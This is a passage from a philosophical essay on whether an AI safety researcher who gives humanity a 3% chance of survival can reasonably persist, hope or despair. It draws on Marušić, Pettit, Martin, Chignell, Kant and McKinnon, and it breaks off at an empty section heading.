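Berislav Marušić thinks she can. His examples are quitting smoking, running a marathon and staying faithful in a marriage, which people often resolve to do and then fail to do. Marušić and a co-author argue in *Agency and Evidence* that a belief about what is up to oneself can rest on practical reasoning. An ordinary belief is supposed to match facts that are independent of it, but a belief that one will do something is supposed to help make itself true, so they hold that the usual demand for evidence doesn't apply. On their view, the researcher should settle whether she will stay by asking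 whether staying is worthwhile. If she consulted the 40% figure instead, she would be predicting her conduct rather than deciding it. She may still use the figure as a reason not to join the field, or to arrange her life so that she doesn't burn out.

Marušić and his co-author hold that a person may rationally conclude that she will follow through even when there is a real chance that she won't, but they concede that she doesn't *know* that she will.

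Marušić's argument applies only to what is up to us. *Grit* (Morton and Paul 2019) quotes his definition, on which something is up to us if and only if we will not fail to do it as long as we try and continue trying. "I will keep working on AI safety" roughly meets this definition. Illness or a lack of funding could stop the researcher, but Marušić treats such things as unexpected conditions that release her from the resolution. "Humanity will survive" does not meet it, because she could try as hard as possible until the last day and everyone could still die. So his argument lets her believe that she will keep working regardless of the statistics, but she has to base her beliefs about humanity's chances on her evidence.

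A campaigner might reply that survival is up to *us*, if "us" means everybody, because nobody would build superintelligence if everyone kept trying not to. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to campaign. But the researcher can only make up her own mind. She has to predict what other people will do, and most of her 97% comes from those predictions.

The same distinction affects what she can promise. The graduate with the medical school place might ask whether she will still be there to supervise him in four years. Marušić's *Belief and Difficult Action* treats promising against the evidence as a further problem, because it may mislead the person who receives the promise. She might instead say "I'll try to stay", but *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out a dilemma that Marušić raises for this answer. If trying includes resisting the temptation to leave, she has again promised something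 that the evidence counts against, and if it doesn't, she has promised too little.

The dilemma arises because the main threat to the promise is that the researcher will change her mind. Humanity's survival is mainly threatened by other things, so "I will try" already commits her to everything she controls, and a stronger promise would only add things outside her control.

### Morton and Paul on persistence

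Morton and Paul object that people who need perseverance seldom know whether success is up to them. Their example is a talented student starting a funded PhD. Many students on the programme drop out, and she has never attempted anything so demanding. She isn't insincere if she treats a failed term paper as evidence about whether continued effort will be enough. She can also commit fully to the degree while expecting to fail, since in their view commitment requires only the belief that success is possible.

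Long projects go through bad periods, and someone who revised her expectations after every setback, and switched whenever another option looked better, would rarely finish anything hard. Morton and Paul's solution is to let a person who has committed herself require stronger evidence than an outsider would before she lowers her estimate of success. In their example, a student who hasn't yet chosen between English, physics and political science may rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has chosen physics, one disastrous exam should not be enough to make her quit.

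Morton and Paul deny that this is just believing what is useful. On their view, the usefulness of persisting is never one of the student's reasons for thinking she will succeed. They claim that evidence about distant, difficult goals is usually inconclusive, so several policies for responding to it are equally reasonable as far as the truth is concerned. Practical considerations may then decide which policy a person has. Philosophers who think that a body of evidence always supports exactly one attitude reject this, and if they are right, Morton and Paul's solution fails.

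Even if they are wrong, the policy has limits. A person must still examine bad news, use it to change her methods and keep track of how much has accumulated. If enough accumulates, she has to lower her estimate sharply. Commitment also doesn't change the meaning of evidence she already had. If an adult has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and never managed it, resolving to have a career as a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable to expect one.

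If someone starts out thinking the chance of success is 3%, this may keep her at 3% for a while when a more detached person would drop to 2%. It gives her no reason to go up to 30%, and it also makes her slower to respond to good news.

The view also faces a technical problem with credences, because Bayes' rule has no threshold below which evidence can be ignored. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view in terms of outright belief and don't work out the details for credences. Suppose the researcher starts at 3% and receives five independent pieces of bad news, each half as likely if success is coming as if failure is. The first should lower her credence to about 1.5%, and all five should lower it to about 0.1%. If she dismisses each one as too weak to act on, she stays at 3%. Perhaps she could reasonably judge each piece to be weaker evidence than an outsider would, but she should still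 lower her credence a little each time.

She may not need to protect her 3% estimate from new evidence. Morton and Paul want to prevent a committed person from quitting too early, and whether the researcher should quit depends mainly on the difference her work makes. News that governments are racing ahead lowers humanity's chances but doesn't show that her tests are useless. So if she resists revising any estimate, it should be her estimate of whether the tests help, and she can revise her p(doom) as readily as an outsider would.

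Even stubbornness about the tests can be a mistake. Morton and Paul think people in severe poverty may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure. A low-income student who persists with a course and fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would recover. A researcher whose work might help companies build dangerous systems sooner has a similar reason to notice quickly if the work is going wrong, though most of the harm would fall on other people.

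### James's climber

Marušić and Morton and Paul all want to protect a person's resolve without letting her believe whatever would help. William James went further in his essay *The Sentiment Of Rationality*, where he imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and can escape from a bad position only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is hopeful and confident, his feet will be steady and he may well land safely. If he is afraid, or thinks it wrong to act on an unverified assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. In *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, Lee presents the passage as an example of a belief that helps to make itself true.

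According to Morton and Paul, such a belief may be justified because it will be true if the person holds it. Being good to hold is not enough to justify it. The 3% researcher can check whether her case meets that standard.

Suppose everyone in AI safety could somehow become fully confident of success, and that this would raise humanity's chance from 3% to 4%. Write *b* for their shared confidence, from 0 to 1, and assume that the benefit grows in proportion to it. Then

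chance of success = 0.03 + 0.01*b*

Complete confidence (*b* = 1) gives a 4% chance of success, and 50% confidence gives a 3.5% chance. Confidence matches the chance it produces when *b* = 0.03 + 0.01*b*. This gives 0.99*b* = 0.03, so *b* is about 0.0303, or 3.03%. Anyone more confident than that is overconfident, even after counting how much her confidence helps.

Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation, so there could be an excellent practical reason to want everyone to have this confidence, even though it wouldn't be accurate. For a shared confidence of even 50% to match the chance of success it produces, full confidence would have to raise that chance from 3% to 97%.

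James's climber can do much better, because his chance of landing safely depends so much on his confidence. Suppose the chance is 30% with no confidence and 95% with full confidence. The same calculation gives a matching confidence of about 86%. Or suppose his chance is 10% if he is less than half confident and 90% if he is more. Then a confidence of either 10% or 90% would be accurate if he held it. His evidence doesn't favor either, so he might as well adopt 90%, which gives him a better chance of surviving.

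A treaty might work a little like that switch, if each government will sign only when it expects the others to. But one researcher's private confidence has almost no effect on what governments expect.

The climber also has the advantage that his only remaining decision is to jump, while the researchers still have to choose between projects. Morton and Paul point out that overconfident people are less likely to notice how much effort and sacrifice a goal requires. Full confidence might therefore make the researchers work harder on the wrong projects, and their chance of success could fall below 3%.

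James attributes the climber's steady feet to "hope and confidence in myself" without saying how much each contributes. A climber who thought he had a 3% chance of making the leap couldn't honestly be confident, but he could still hope to reach the other side.

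## What hope is and how it differs from optimism

Hope requires much less than the confidence that steadies James's climber. On the standard account, a person hopes for an outcome if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain, meaning that her credence in it is above 0 and below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017) quotes a version by J. P. Day, who required only that the hoper want the outcome and think it has some degree of probability, "however small".

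The lower limit excludes mere wishes. People can wish they could fly, but they don't hope to. The upper limit excludes certainties. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, points out that someone watching a replay of a match he knows his team won can savour the victory but can't hope for it.

An optimist thinks the outcome is more likely than not, so her credence is above 0.5. The 3% researcher wants humanity to survive but has a credence of 0.03 that it will, so she hopes for survival without being optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a looser kind of optimism, thinking an outcome more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. She would be an optimist in this sense if her colleagues all put the chance of survival at 1%.

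Almost everyone who writes about hope agrees that it requires no minimum probability. Palmqvist is an exception. In discussing a prisoner who hopes to escape, he thinks a one-in-a-million chance is not a live possibility, so he raises the chance to one in twenty. If one in twenty were the minimum, the 3% researcher would fall just short. But Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, sees no reason for the change, because people do hope for things they consider less likely than one in twenty, whether or not it is reasonable to do so.

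### Three patients with the same odds

The standard account has few defenders today, largely because of an example from Martin's *How We Hope* (2013). Two patients, Alan and Bess, have apparently terminal cancer and no other treatment left, so they join an early trial of an experimental drug. In Milona's retelling in *Finding Hope*, both know that the chance of a cure is under 1%, and they want it equally strongly. Alan says he hopes for a cure, but he keeps pointing out how poor the odds are and says he enrolled to benefit others. Bess can't help fantasising about recovery, and she says the small chance keeps her spirits up and is the reason she joined.

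*Hope and Agency* adds a third patient, Chris, who wants to recover and accepts the same odds. When he hears how small the chance is, he despairs.

On the standard account, all three patients hope. Philosophers who raise the *despair objection* say this must be wrong about Chris, since nobody can both hope for something and despair of it. A defender might reply that Chris has stopped believing a cure is possible, but Chris can still state the odds correctly. The *substantial-hope objection* is that the standard account can't explain why hope sustains effort, because it describes Bess and Alan in the same way even though only Bess's hope keeps her going.

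The 3% researcher's odds are more than three times as good as theirs, and she could resemble any of them. She might work mainly out of duty, as Alan enrolled mainly for other people's sake. The 3% chance might sustain her, or she might despair and keep working because she needs the salary. We can't tell which from what she wants and the odds she gives.

The trial gives Bess almost all the chance she has, whereas the researcher's work raises humanity's chance by perhaps one in ten million, or one part in 300,000 of the 3%. Any hope that sustains the researcher's work has to do so even though the outcome hardly depends on her.

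### Picturing success and attending to it

Luc Bovens proposed that hope also involves mental imaging, meaning some thought about the desired outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that despairing people do this too. Chris can picture himself well again, and doing so may be part of what upsets him. The 3% researcher could imagine her niece's children playing in a garden in 2080 and feel worse.

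Cheshire Calhoun distinguishes the future people plan for from the future as it feels to them, and she holds that a hopeful person's felt future includes success. She thinks this felt picture motivates people independently of their desires. On this view, the researcher could plan on 3% odds and still picture a world with people in it when she thinks of herself at seventy. That would explain how she stays cheerful without changing her forecast. But she may struggle to picture success in any detail, since nobody knows much about how people would live alongside a superintelligence that turned out well. Jonathan Lear's radical hope, which is hope for a good that nobody can yet describe, may suit her better in that respect.

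Chignell thinks the missing element is attention. Someone who hopes tends to focus on the outcome *as possible*, and considerations against it, such as its improbability or riskiness, tend not to be more prominent in her mind. He illustrates this with Andy and Red, the prisoners in *The Shawshank Redemption*, who want to escape equally badly and agree about the odds. Andy, who hopes, says the chance is only one in a million, but it's possible. Red, who despairs, says it's possible, but the chance is only one in a million.

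Two safety researchers with the same p(doom) can differ in this way. Chignell also allows for bad days, because he describes what a person is disposed to do in ordinary circumstances. He imagines a father who hopes his children will live to at least eighty but seldom thinks about it unless something threatens their future. The 3% researcher's job makes her think about such threats all week. She may still hope, if she would dwell on the possibility of survival whenever her work wasn't making her think about the danger.

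People have some control over what they attend to, so a researcher who expects catastrophe could make herself more hopeful without changing how likely she thinks success is. Chignell thinks directing attention this way can help sustain resolve. However, he holds that effort and persistence often accompany hope but aren't part of it, so a researcher could count as hopeful on his account while doing very little.

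### Other people, fate and the strength of desire

Ariel Meirav distinguishes hope from despair by how people see the things they don't control. In his example, a man comes home excited about a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money just as much and agrees that the chance of winning is 1 in 100,000, but she is only amused. Meirav would say that the husband sees something outside himself, perhaps fate, as being on his side. On this view, a person hopes if they see the external factor as good and despairs if they don't.

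Milona thinks this fails in both directions. Someone looking for a job can despair even though her family and several social programmes are helping her, and someone else can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result. The 3% researcher may well hope in the second way, if she thinks the AI companies are reckless and the governments inattentive but hopes they will end up with a treaty anyway. Thinking better of other people also tends to raise one's estimate of the odds, as it did for Soares after the Puerto Rico conference. So it is hard to find a case in AI safety where a kinder view of the world produced hope without also producing some optimism.

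Milona himself wants to keep desire and belief as the only ingredients of hope and to say more about how they fit together. His example is Cynthia, who is eating at a restaurant and assumes she will order a slice of pie at the end. Then she hears that the kitchen often runs out, and she starts trying to catch the waiter's eye. Her belief that she might or might not get the pie now directly shapes her desire for it, which turns the desire into hope. In despair, the belief that the outcome is possible doesn't shape the desire in this way. A sports fan may concede that his team has a chance, but if his desire responds only to the belief that they will lose, he may not bother to watch.

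The 3% researcher probably believes both that humanity might make it and that it won't. On this view, she hopes as long as the first belief directly shapes her desire, and she despairs when it stops doing so. Milona suggests that having both beliefs may explain why people waver so often between hope and despair.

He also doubts that Alan and Bess want a cure equally. A desire's strength includes how much it moves a person to act, how much of her attention it takes up and how it feels. If Bess's desire leads her to join the trial and daydream about a cure while Alan's does neither, hers is stronger. If the two desires are equal in all these respects, Milona would say that Alan hopes as much as Bess does and merely has a different attitude towards his hope.

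Strong desires don't have to be noticeable every day. Milona describes a woman who longs to work at a big-city art museum. She rarely thinks about it, but the desire dominates her thoughts whenever a job comes up, and it is partly why she takes evening classes in art history. A researcher who spends most weeks fixing code without thinking about humanity's survival could still have this kind of deep hope for it.

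Chignell objects that this version still counts some despairing people as hopeful. Red could want to escape, watch Andy dig month after month, and keep thinking of escape as something that might happen, yet still despair of it. Similarly, someone can want to avoid an AI catastrophe and follow every development in AI policy, yet despair of avoiding it.

### Pettit on acting as if the odds were good

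Pettit accepts that desire and a belief in possibility are enough for hope in a superficial sense. He is more interested in what people do when they pin their hopes on something, and he approaches this through its opposite, precaution. He adapts an example from Bratman in which a homeowner has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder. Pettit thinks she should put her belief about the price "offline" and make all her other decisions as if the work will cost $110,000.

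Pettit grants that a decision theorist could explain her choices, much as Paglieri does, by her beliefs and her fear of overspending. But few people know their probabilities and preferences well enough to use advice in that form, and anyone who did would have to revise her plans every time the price of timber changed. The $110,000 figure is easy to understand and stays the same.

Hope in what Pettit calls the substantial sense has a parallel structure:

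1. A person wants an outcome and thinks it may or may not happen, but her confidence may be so low that she loses heart and stops making an effort.
2. Because of this danger, she acts as if the outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening.
3. Acting this way keeps her going. It also keeps her steady when new evidence would otherwise lift and sink her spirits.

He calls this "cognitive resolve". By contrast, he sees optimism as a spontaneous and perhaps unconscious habit of forming rosy beliefs. A hoper keeps up her hope on purpose and can openly admit it. Even an optimist may need such hope, because she might lose her confidence after a bad week.

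Suppose the researcher's estimate of the chance of success drops from 3% to 2% when a company announces a powerful new model, then rises to 5% when two governments begin talks. If her effort were proportional to her estimate, she would work two and a half times as hard after the talks began as after the announcement, even though neither event may have changed how useful her tests are. Cognitive resolve would keep her effort steady.

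Pettit claims only that hope can preserve a chance of success, not that it can raise it. Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which lowers the chance further. If they hope, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". James's climber, by contrast, could raise his chance of landing safely by believing in it. For the researcher, hope preserves her own tiny contribution. If she loses heart, that contribution is gone, though humanity's 3% chance stays practically the same.

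Pettit's account of hope is the closest to acceptance. A researcher who hopes in this way assumes good odds for practical purposes without changing her credence. The limits on acceptance therefore apply to her too, and she should drop that assumption whenever she compares projects.

Pettit denies that any of this is self-deception, since the homeowner can tell herself that her builder is reliable and still budget for a higher bill. But he allows that someone who hopes may ask others not to go through the evidence with her, because hearing it might end her hope. A cancer patient can reasonably skip the survival statistics if she has already made her treatment decisions. The 3% researcher can't do the same, because reading bad news about AI is a large part of her job.

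Pettit also thinks groups depend on this kind of hope. Each member doubts whether the others will do their part and whether it will be enough. They start working together because they openly act as if everyone will contribute and the effort will succeed, and each knows the others are doing the same. Groups break up when members return to their private, usually gloomier beliefs. A safety team whose members all privately put the chance of success at 3% could work like this for years, but a new graduate joining the team might not realise that the confident talk in meetings is a convention.

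### Whether cognitive resolve is hope at all

*Hope and Agency* raises two doubts about Pettit's account. One is that people in serious trouble may be unable to do what he describes. Setting aside an extra $10,000 is fairly easy, because only money is at stake, but someone who has just heard a terrible prognosis may be far too upset to reason her way to a strategy. Pettit's partial answer is that people often hope spontaneously, and that their hope can be rational even if they never reasoned about it.

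The other doubt is that cognitive resolve may not feel like hope. People who hope for something know they don't fully control it, so they feel exposed and anxious. Seneca, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the escort handcuffed to him. Cognitive resolve is supposed to put people back in control. According to *Hope and Agency*, this makes it closer to Stoic calm, and the Stoics saw no value in hope. The paper's example is someone waiting at a hospital while a person she loves undergoes surgery that will probably fail. She may hope desperately, but it would be jarring, and almost presumptuous, if she set the odds aside and began planning for afterwards.

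The 3% researcher is a little like this woman, since she controls almost nothing that will decide whether humanity survives. But the researcher has work to do in the meantime, while the woman in the waiting room can only wait. Cognitive resolve might describe the researcher's feelings poorly and still be a good way for her to get that work done.

Milona makes the related complaint that a resolution about a hope is different from the hope itself. A nervous passenger who resolves to ignore her fear and boards the plane isn't less afraid because of her resolution. Someone who has hoped for years to perform on Broadway may give up trying because of the strain on her family and still hope for it as deeply as ever. The 3% researcher could leave the field to look after her father without hoping any less that humanity survives.

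### Martin on odds that are good enough

Martin agrees with Pettit that hopeful people are disposed to act as if the outcome will happen or is likely, but she thinks he is wrong about why. In a passage that *Hope and Agency* quotes, she says they act this way because they see the probability "as good enough to permit it". Bess sees that her chance is under 1% and decides that this is enough to act on, without assuming that her odds are better.

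As Milona describes the account, a person hopes in the fullest sense if she wants an outcome, thinks it possible but not certain, and meets two further conditions. She believes the probability permits her to treat her desire as a reason for hopeful thoughts, feelings and plans, and she does treat it, along with whatever makes the outcome attractive, as a sufficient reason for them. Alan doesn't treat his desire for a cure as such a reason. *Hopes and Dreams* (2010) therefore concludes that hope has no motivating force of its own, only that of a desire the person endorses.

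Calling the odds good enough to act on is a practical judgement, so it depends on what is at stake. Few people would pay $1,000 for a 3% chance of winning $2,000, but many would pay it for a 3% chance of saving their child. Two people can therefore agree about the odds and disagree about whether to try, without either being wrong about the facts.

People often act on a 3% chance without pretending the odds are better. An actor who goes to fifty auditions, each with an independent 3% chance, has about a 78% chance of getting at least one part (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). But humanity may get only one attempt, so the researcher has to find a single 3% chance good enough, as Bess did with a smaller one. Unlike Bess, the researcher also has to ask whether her own tiny share of that chance is worth a career. A 3% chance that we survive isn't enough to answer this, though it might be if her work adds to that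 chance.

Martin's account also better fits how hopeful people prepare for failure. Bess might write her will and arrange care for her family, and nobody would conclude she had stopped hoping. That is hard to explain if hoping means acting as if she will probably live.

The researcher has decisions like this too. Suppose she and her sister want to walk across Spain, and the trip would be worth 1 to them now and 2 after they have both retired, but the catastrophe, if it comes, will come before then. If she acts as if humanity had a 60% chance, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she puts off the trip. At her real odds, waiting is worth only 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, so she should go now. Pettit could answer that a hoper sets her beliefs aside only "for current practical purposes", so the researcher can assume good odds at work and use her real ones at home, though she would then have to keep the assumption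 from influencing her decisions at home.

Martin's account fits poorly with hopes that people reject. Milona discusses Bovens's example of a motor-racing fan who hopes to see a crash and is ashamed of it. Someone in AI safety might similarly catch herself hoping for a small AI disaster, bad enough to frighten governments into acting. She doesn't think this desire gives her a reason to do anything, and she would be horrified if a colleague thought so, yet she still hopes for it. The account works better for hopes that people endorse, such as the 3% researcher's hope that humanity survives.

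### When the odds get worse

Suppose the talks between the two governments collapse and the researcher's credence falls from 3% to 0.5%. If she hopes in Pettit's way, she carries on as before, because she adopted the assumption to protect herself from news like this. That is useful if her tests still help. But if she is working on the fifteen-year theory, which depended on governments slowing AI down, the news is a strong reason to switch projects, and she has trained herself not to react to it.

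If she hopes in Martin's way, she keeps relying on her credence, so she has to keep asking whether the odds are good enough. This makes her more likely to notice that the theory has lost most of its point, but also more likely to quit for a bad reason. No rule sets how low the odds must be before she should quit, so her mood on a bad day could easily decide it.

Which account of hope fits may depend on the person. Martin's describes people well if a 3% chance of saving everyone is enough to make them want to start at once, without assuming better odds. Pettit had in mind people who agree that 3% is worth trying for but still can't make themselves start work. Telling them that the odds are good enough won't help, because they already think so.

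## Whether hope at very low odds is reasonable or needed

A person can hope at odds of 3%, and philosophers use two standards to judge whether she should. The evidential standard is whether the outcome is really possible and she has good grounds for thinking so. The practical standard is whether hoping serves her ends or is worth something in itself. A hope can meet the first standard and fail the second, as when a man has good evidence that his ex-wife could come back but wastes ten years hoping for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin gives the practical standard priority, while Miriam McCormick thinks the two count equally.

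### Whether 3% is likely enough

Under Andy Mueller's version of the evidential standard, it is irrational to hope for something you know won't happen. The researcher who gives success a 3% chance meets this standard because they don't know that they will fail. Even lottery ticket holders meet it before the draw, since they don't yet know that they will lose.

Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale set a higher standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that an outcome must reach some minimum probability before it is rational to hope for it. Moellendorf's minimum can't be very high, because *Climate Hope*, La Vie des idées' review of his 2022 book on climate change, reports that people can hope for the improbable as long as it is possible.

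One reason to require minimum odds for hope is that hoping can displace more useful attitudes, as Moellendorf points out. A patient who thinks only about a cure, for example, may never say goodbye to her friends. But this is a reason to weigh the odds against what is at stake, as Martin does, rather than set a fixed minimum.

A fixed minimum also gives odd results when an outcome can happen in several ways. Suppose again that the researcher's 3% consists of a 2% chance of a permanent ban on superintelligence and a 1% chance that somebody builds it safely. If the minimum were 2.5%, she could reasonably hope that humanity survives but couldn't reasonably hope for either of the two ways that could happen.

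Someone hoping at very low odds may need an idea of how success could happen more than a minimum probability of it. Chignell, in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, argues that a hope serious enough to organise a life around requires a moderately clear idea of how the outcome could come about, given the people and things that exist. It would be hard to devote oneself to perpetual peace with no idea how the world could get there. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, gives a counterexample to a similar view held by Jack Kwong. Someone who despairs about the melting ice caps hears from a credible climate scientist that there may be a solution. She is filled with hope, though she has no idea what the solution is.

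Two researchers may both put the chance of success at 3%, but for different reasons. One can describe a treaty, the governments that might sign it and the event that might push them to. The other sees no way to succeed and says 3% only because she may have misunderstood something. If Milona is right, the second researcher can hope too, but she has much less to plan around, and her most useful project may be to find out whether she is wrong.

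### What hoping is good for

Bovens describes an argument against hope. If we hope for something and don't get it, we are disappointed, but we would be just as pleased to get it without having hoped. The usual answer is that hope makes success more likely. In Milona's example, a woman who hopes for a job will search, train and prepare for interviews, which she probably wouldn't do without hope.

Bovens thinks hope can also be valuable when it has no effect on the outcome. Imagining the outcome is pleasant, it teaches people something about themselves, and spending time thinking about another person's welfare is part of loving them. The last reason still applies at odds of 3%, because a researcher who hopes that her niece will grow old is partly just loving her niece, whatever the odds. The pleasure is less reliable, since such thoughts may upset her. If a catastrophe kills everyone quickly,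 it will leave little time for disappointment. She is more likely to be disappointed beforehand, each time good news turns out to be nothing.

Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl argue that some hopes are part of who a person is. Someone who sees herself as committed to relieving hunger hopes to relieve it, and she has a reason to keep that hope even if it doesn't make her more effective. Many people in AI safety could say something similar. But such a hope gives a person a motive to ignore bad news, because accepting it could mean losing part of her identity.

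Lee-Ann Chae gives the example of Vedran Smailović, a cellist who played for 22 days in a ruined marketplace during the siege of Sarajevo, with snipers nearby. He knew he was unlikely to bring about peace, but Chae thinks his playing was still valuable because playing music in a marketplace is part of what peace consists of. Some AI safety work is valuable in the same way. When researchers at rival companies share their safety results openly, they already do what everyone would do in a world that handled AI well. But most of the work doesn't have this kind of value. Nobody would test models for dangerous behaviour if there were no danger, so the 3% researcher's tests are worth running only if they might help.

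Victoria McGeer criticises wishful hope, in which people leave the outcome entirely to others. Stockdale defends it in some cases, such as that of a poor single mother with several jobs. She may have no time to fight for racial equality, but hoping for it may still do her good. Most people who hope that AI turns out well are in a similar position, since they can do very little about it. The researcher can do something, but she too has to leave most of the outcome to others.

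### Kant and the danger of demoralisation

Immanuel Kant counted "What may I hope?" among the basic questions of philosophy. He answered that people ought to do what is right, and that they may hope for the just world that right action aims at unless someone proves it impossible. In an essay of 1793 he wrote that doubts drawn from history could not excuse him from this duty "as long as these doubts cannot be made quite certain", a standard by which a 3% chance of success is more than enough to justify hope.

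Kant also argued that this hope justifies faith in God, who alone could make sure that good people end up happy. Chignell (2023), in *Demoralization and Hope*, distinguishes three versions of the argument. In the first, we ought to will a perfectly just world, so we may hope for one, and serious hope commits us to whatever would make it achievable. Critics ask why we must will all of it and not just our own part. In the second, which leaves out hope, we must be able to bring about such a world if we ought to. Chignell doubts this, because duty might require people to pursue what they regard as a lost cause.

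He prefers the third version, from the 1790s, which relies on claims about human psychology. Without its conclusion about God, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person ought to do what is right.
2. If she couldn't hope for a just world, she would be discouraged.
3. Her discouragement would weaken her resolve to do what she still thinks is right.
4. Losing her resolve would be morally bad, so she has a moral reason to keep hoping.
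5. Serious hope involves a firm commitment to the outcome's being achievable in the actual world.
6. So she has a moral reason to make that commitment.

Chignell calls both the discouragement and the loss of resolve "demoralization". Kant's example is a righteous atheist, like the philosopher Spinoza, who wants no reward for himself. He watches honest people suffer poverty, illness and early death, and expects everyone, honest or not, to end up in the same grave. Kant thinks even this man must either give up or accept that God exists.

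One objection to the argument is that it involves self-deception. Allen Wood compares the argument to a bribe for believing that seven isn't a prime number. Chignell replies that Kant recommends *Glaube*, a voluntary commitment closer to acceptance than to ordinary belief. The evidence must leave the question open for someone to make this commitment, and the person has to drop the commitment if it turns out to do moral harm.

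These conditions limit what the argument can do for a researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 3%. Her evidence points strongly towards failure, and Chignell says that for Kant, moral arguments can't support a claim we have strong reason to reject. So she is not justified in committing herself to "we will succeed", even if doing so would make her work much better. She may commit herself to "success is achievable", but she already believes that. The argument can still give her a reason to pay more attention to that possibility.

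Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may be demoralised less by humanity's odds than by how little she contributes. Chignell adapts the argument to this problem. He imagines a woman called Hope who boycotts factory-farmed chicken because she thinks buying it is wrong, whether or not her purchase has any effect. She is still discouraged by how unlikely she is to make a difference. The industry slaughters 2,000 birds a second. Even if each sandwich contains a twentieth of a chicken, her chance of sparing a bird by skipping one is far below one in twenty, because suppliers order in bulk. She is liable to give in after a few drinks with colleagues.

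Chignell looks for something the shopper could hope for. Her purchase might be the one that would have triggered an order for another 5,000 chicks, but the chance is so small that she will struggle to keep her mind on it. Her example might cause many others to abstain, but that is believable only for celebrities and the like. He settles on a third possibility, that her decision is *evidence* of what others will do, since the same reasons may move them. He thinks we can't tell whether this is true, which leaves her free to accept it. It is especially plausible if she has poor willpower, because if she can manage to abstain, many other people can too.

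The 3% researcher could try the same reasoning. Suppose 2,000 people resemble her so closely that if she stays in the field, they probably will too. If each of them raises humanity's chance of survival by one in ten million, and their effects add up, together they raise it by 0.02 percentage points. That is worth 1.6 million lives in expectation, which may hearten her more than her own 800. But she can find out a lot about who stays in AI safety, so her evidence may already settle whether the others will stay. She also shouldn't credit herself with the group's 1.6 million lives when she compares this job with another, because her staying doesn't cause the others to stay.

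Chignell accepts that steps 2 and 3 aren't true of everybody. He allows for "moral pillars", who can keep going on much less, and a few saints who can keep going in the face of complete meaninglessness, but he assumes both are rare. He also thinks long odds make it harder to focus on an outcome as possible, so people who are discouraged at 3% will find hope harder to sustain than people at 30%.

### McKinnon's case against despair

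In *Climate Change* (2014), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon defends hope without relying on God or on other people's decisions. She asks whether people who care about the climate are right to despair of making a difference by cutting their own emissions. She finds two thoughts behind this despair: that nothing they do will make a difference, and that they are unable to make one.

McKinnon answers the first thought by arguing that if turning up one thermostat contributes nothing to climate change, neither does any other individual act, which would mean that humans didn't cause climate change. A despairing person could reply that her emissions contribute something, but too little for anyone to notice. McKinnon responds with Shelly Kagan's example of a torture machine with a thousand switches. Each switch increases the current by too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together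 cause terrible pain. Kagan argues that this description can't be right. The victim says he feels no pain when all the switches are off and says he is in pain when they are all on, so his answer must change at some point, and at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. McKinnon concludes that some emissions must likewise make a noticeable difference to the climate, and that the despairing person's could be among them.

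This shows only that a person *could* make a noticeable difference. McKinnon uses "despair" to cover both people who judge success impossible and people who judge it extremely improbable, and her argument doesn't answer the second group. To answer them, it must also consider how large the difference could be. If one switch in the thousand did all the harm and nobody knew which, each torturer would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing all of it, and that would be an excellent reason not to flip the switch. The researcher's work can be worthwhile for the same reason. The case for her work is less secure than the climate case, however, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total in the atmosphere, while a paper on AI safety may achieve nothing or help a company build a dangerous system sooner.

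McKinnon's answer to the second thought relies on David Estlund's account of ability, which says that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Someone who can't bring herself to drive less is therefore still able to. But McKinnon says that anyone who hopes to stop climate change single-handedly *should* despair of doing so. Likewise, the 3% researcher should despair of saving humanity on her own and hope to help.

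McKinnon also concedes that people are better off abandoning an aim that really is impossible or extremely unlikely, and she calls despair tragic only when it rests on a mistake. She doesn't say how low the odds must be. If 3% is low enough, and the estimate is right, her argument implies that the researcher should stop hoping for humanity's survival. The researcher could still hope to help, but that seems a strange hope to keep if helping means raising the odds of an outcome she no longer hopes for.

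The researcher could hope for something less than survival. In McKinnon's view, even the worst climate outcomes leave people with better and worse options (Irish Times, 2022). If humanity dwindled to a few thousand people on a ravaged island, their leaders could burn everything in one bonfire or share it out so that some of them lived. Extinction would leave no one with any options, but people can still affect when it happens. A year's delay would give eight billion people another year of life. Work with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that delay is worth 8,000 years of life in expectation, and the researcher may think delay is much more likely than survival.

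Some philosophers defend despair. Menges and Altehenger, in *The Value of Climate Despair*, argue that it is a particularly apt way of recognising how severe climate change is. *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* also opposes the majority view among philosophers that despair about the climate is irrational, and cites McKinnon as an example of that view. The two sides may partly be talking about different things. McKinnon objects to despair mainly because it weakens the will, and a person can recognise how bad things are without giving up. She mentions someone who despairs of an aim but keeps working towards it because of a promise to a loved one who has since died.

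Anger can also keep people going. Milona describes Stockdale's account, in which bitterness is anger at a wrong combined with a loss of hope that anyone will put it right. Stockdale thinks bitterness can be justified and that it draws attention to injustice. A researcher who has lost all hope that AI companies will restrain themselves might campaign against them for years out of anger. In *How to Blow Up Climate Despair*, McKean (2024) asks whether political action on the climate needs hope at all.

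### Whether hope makes people act

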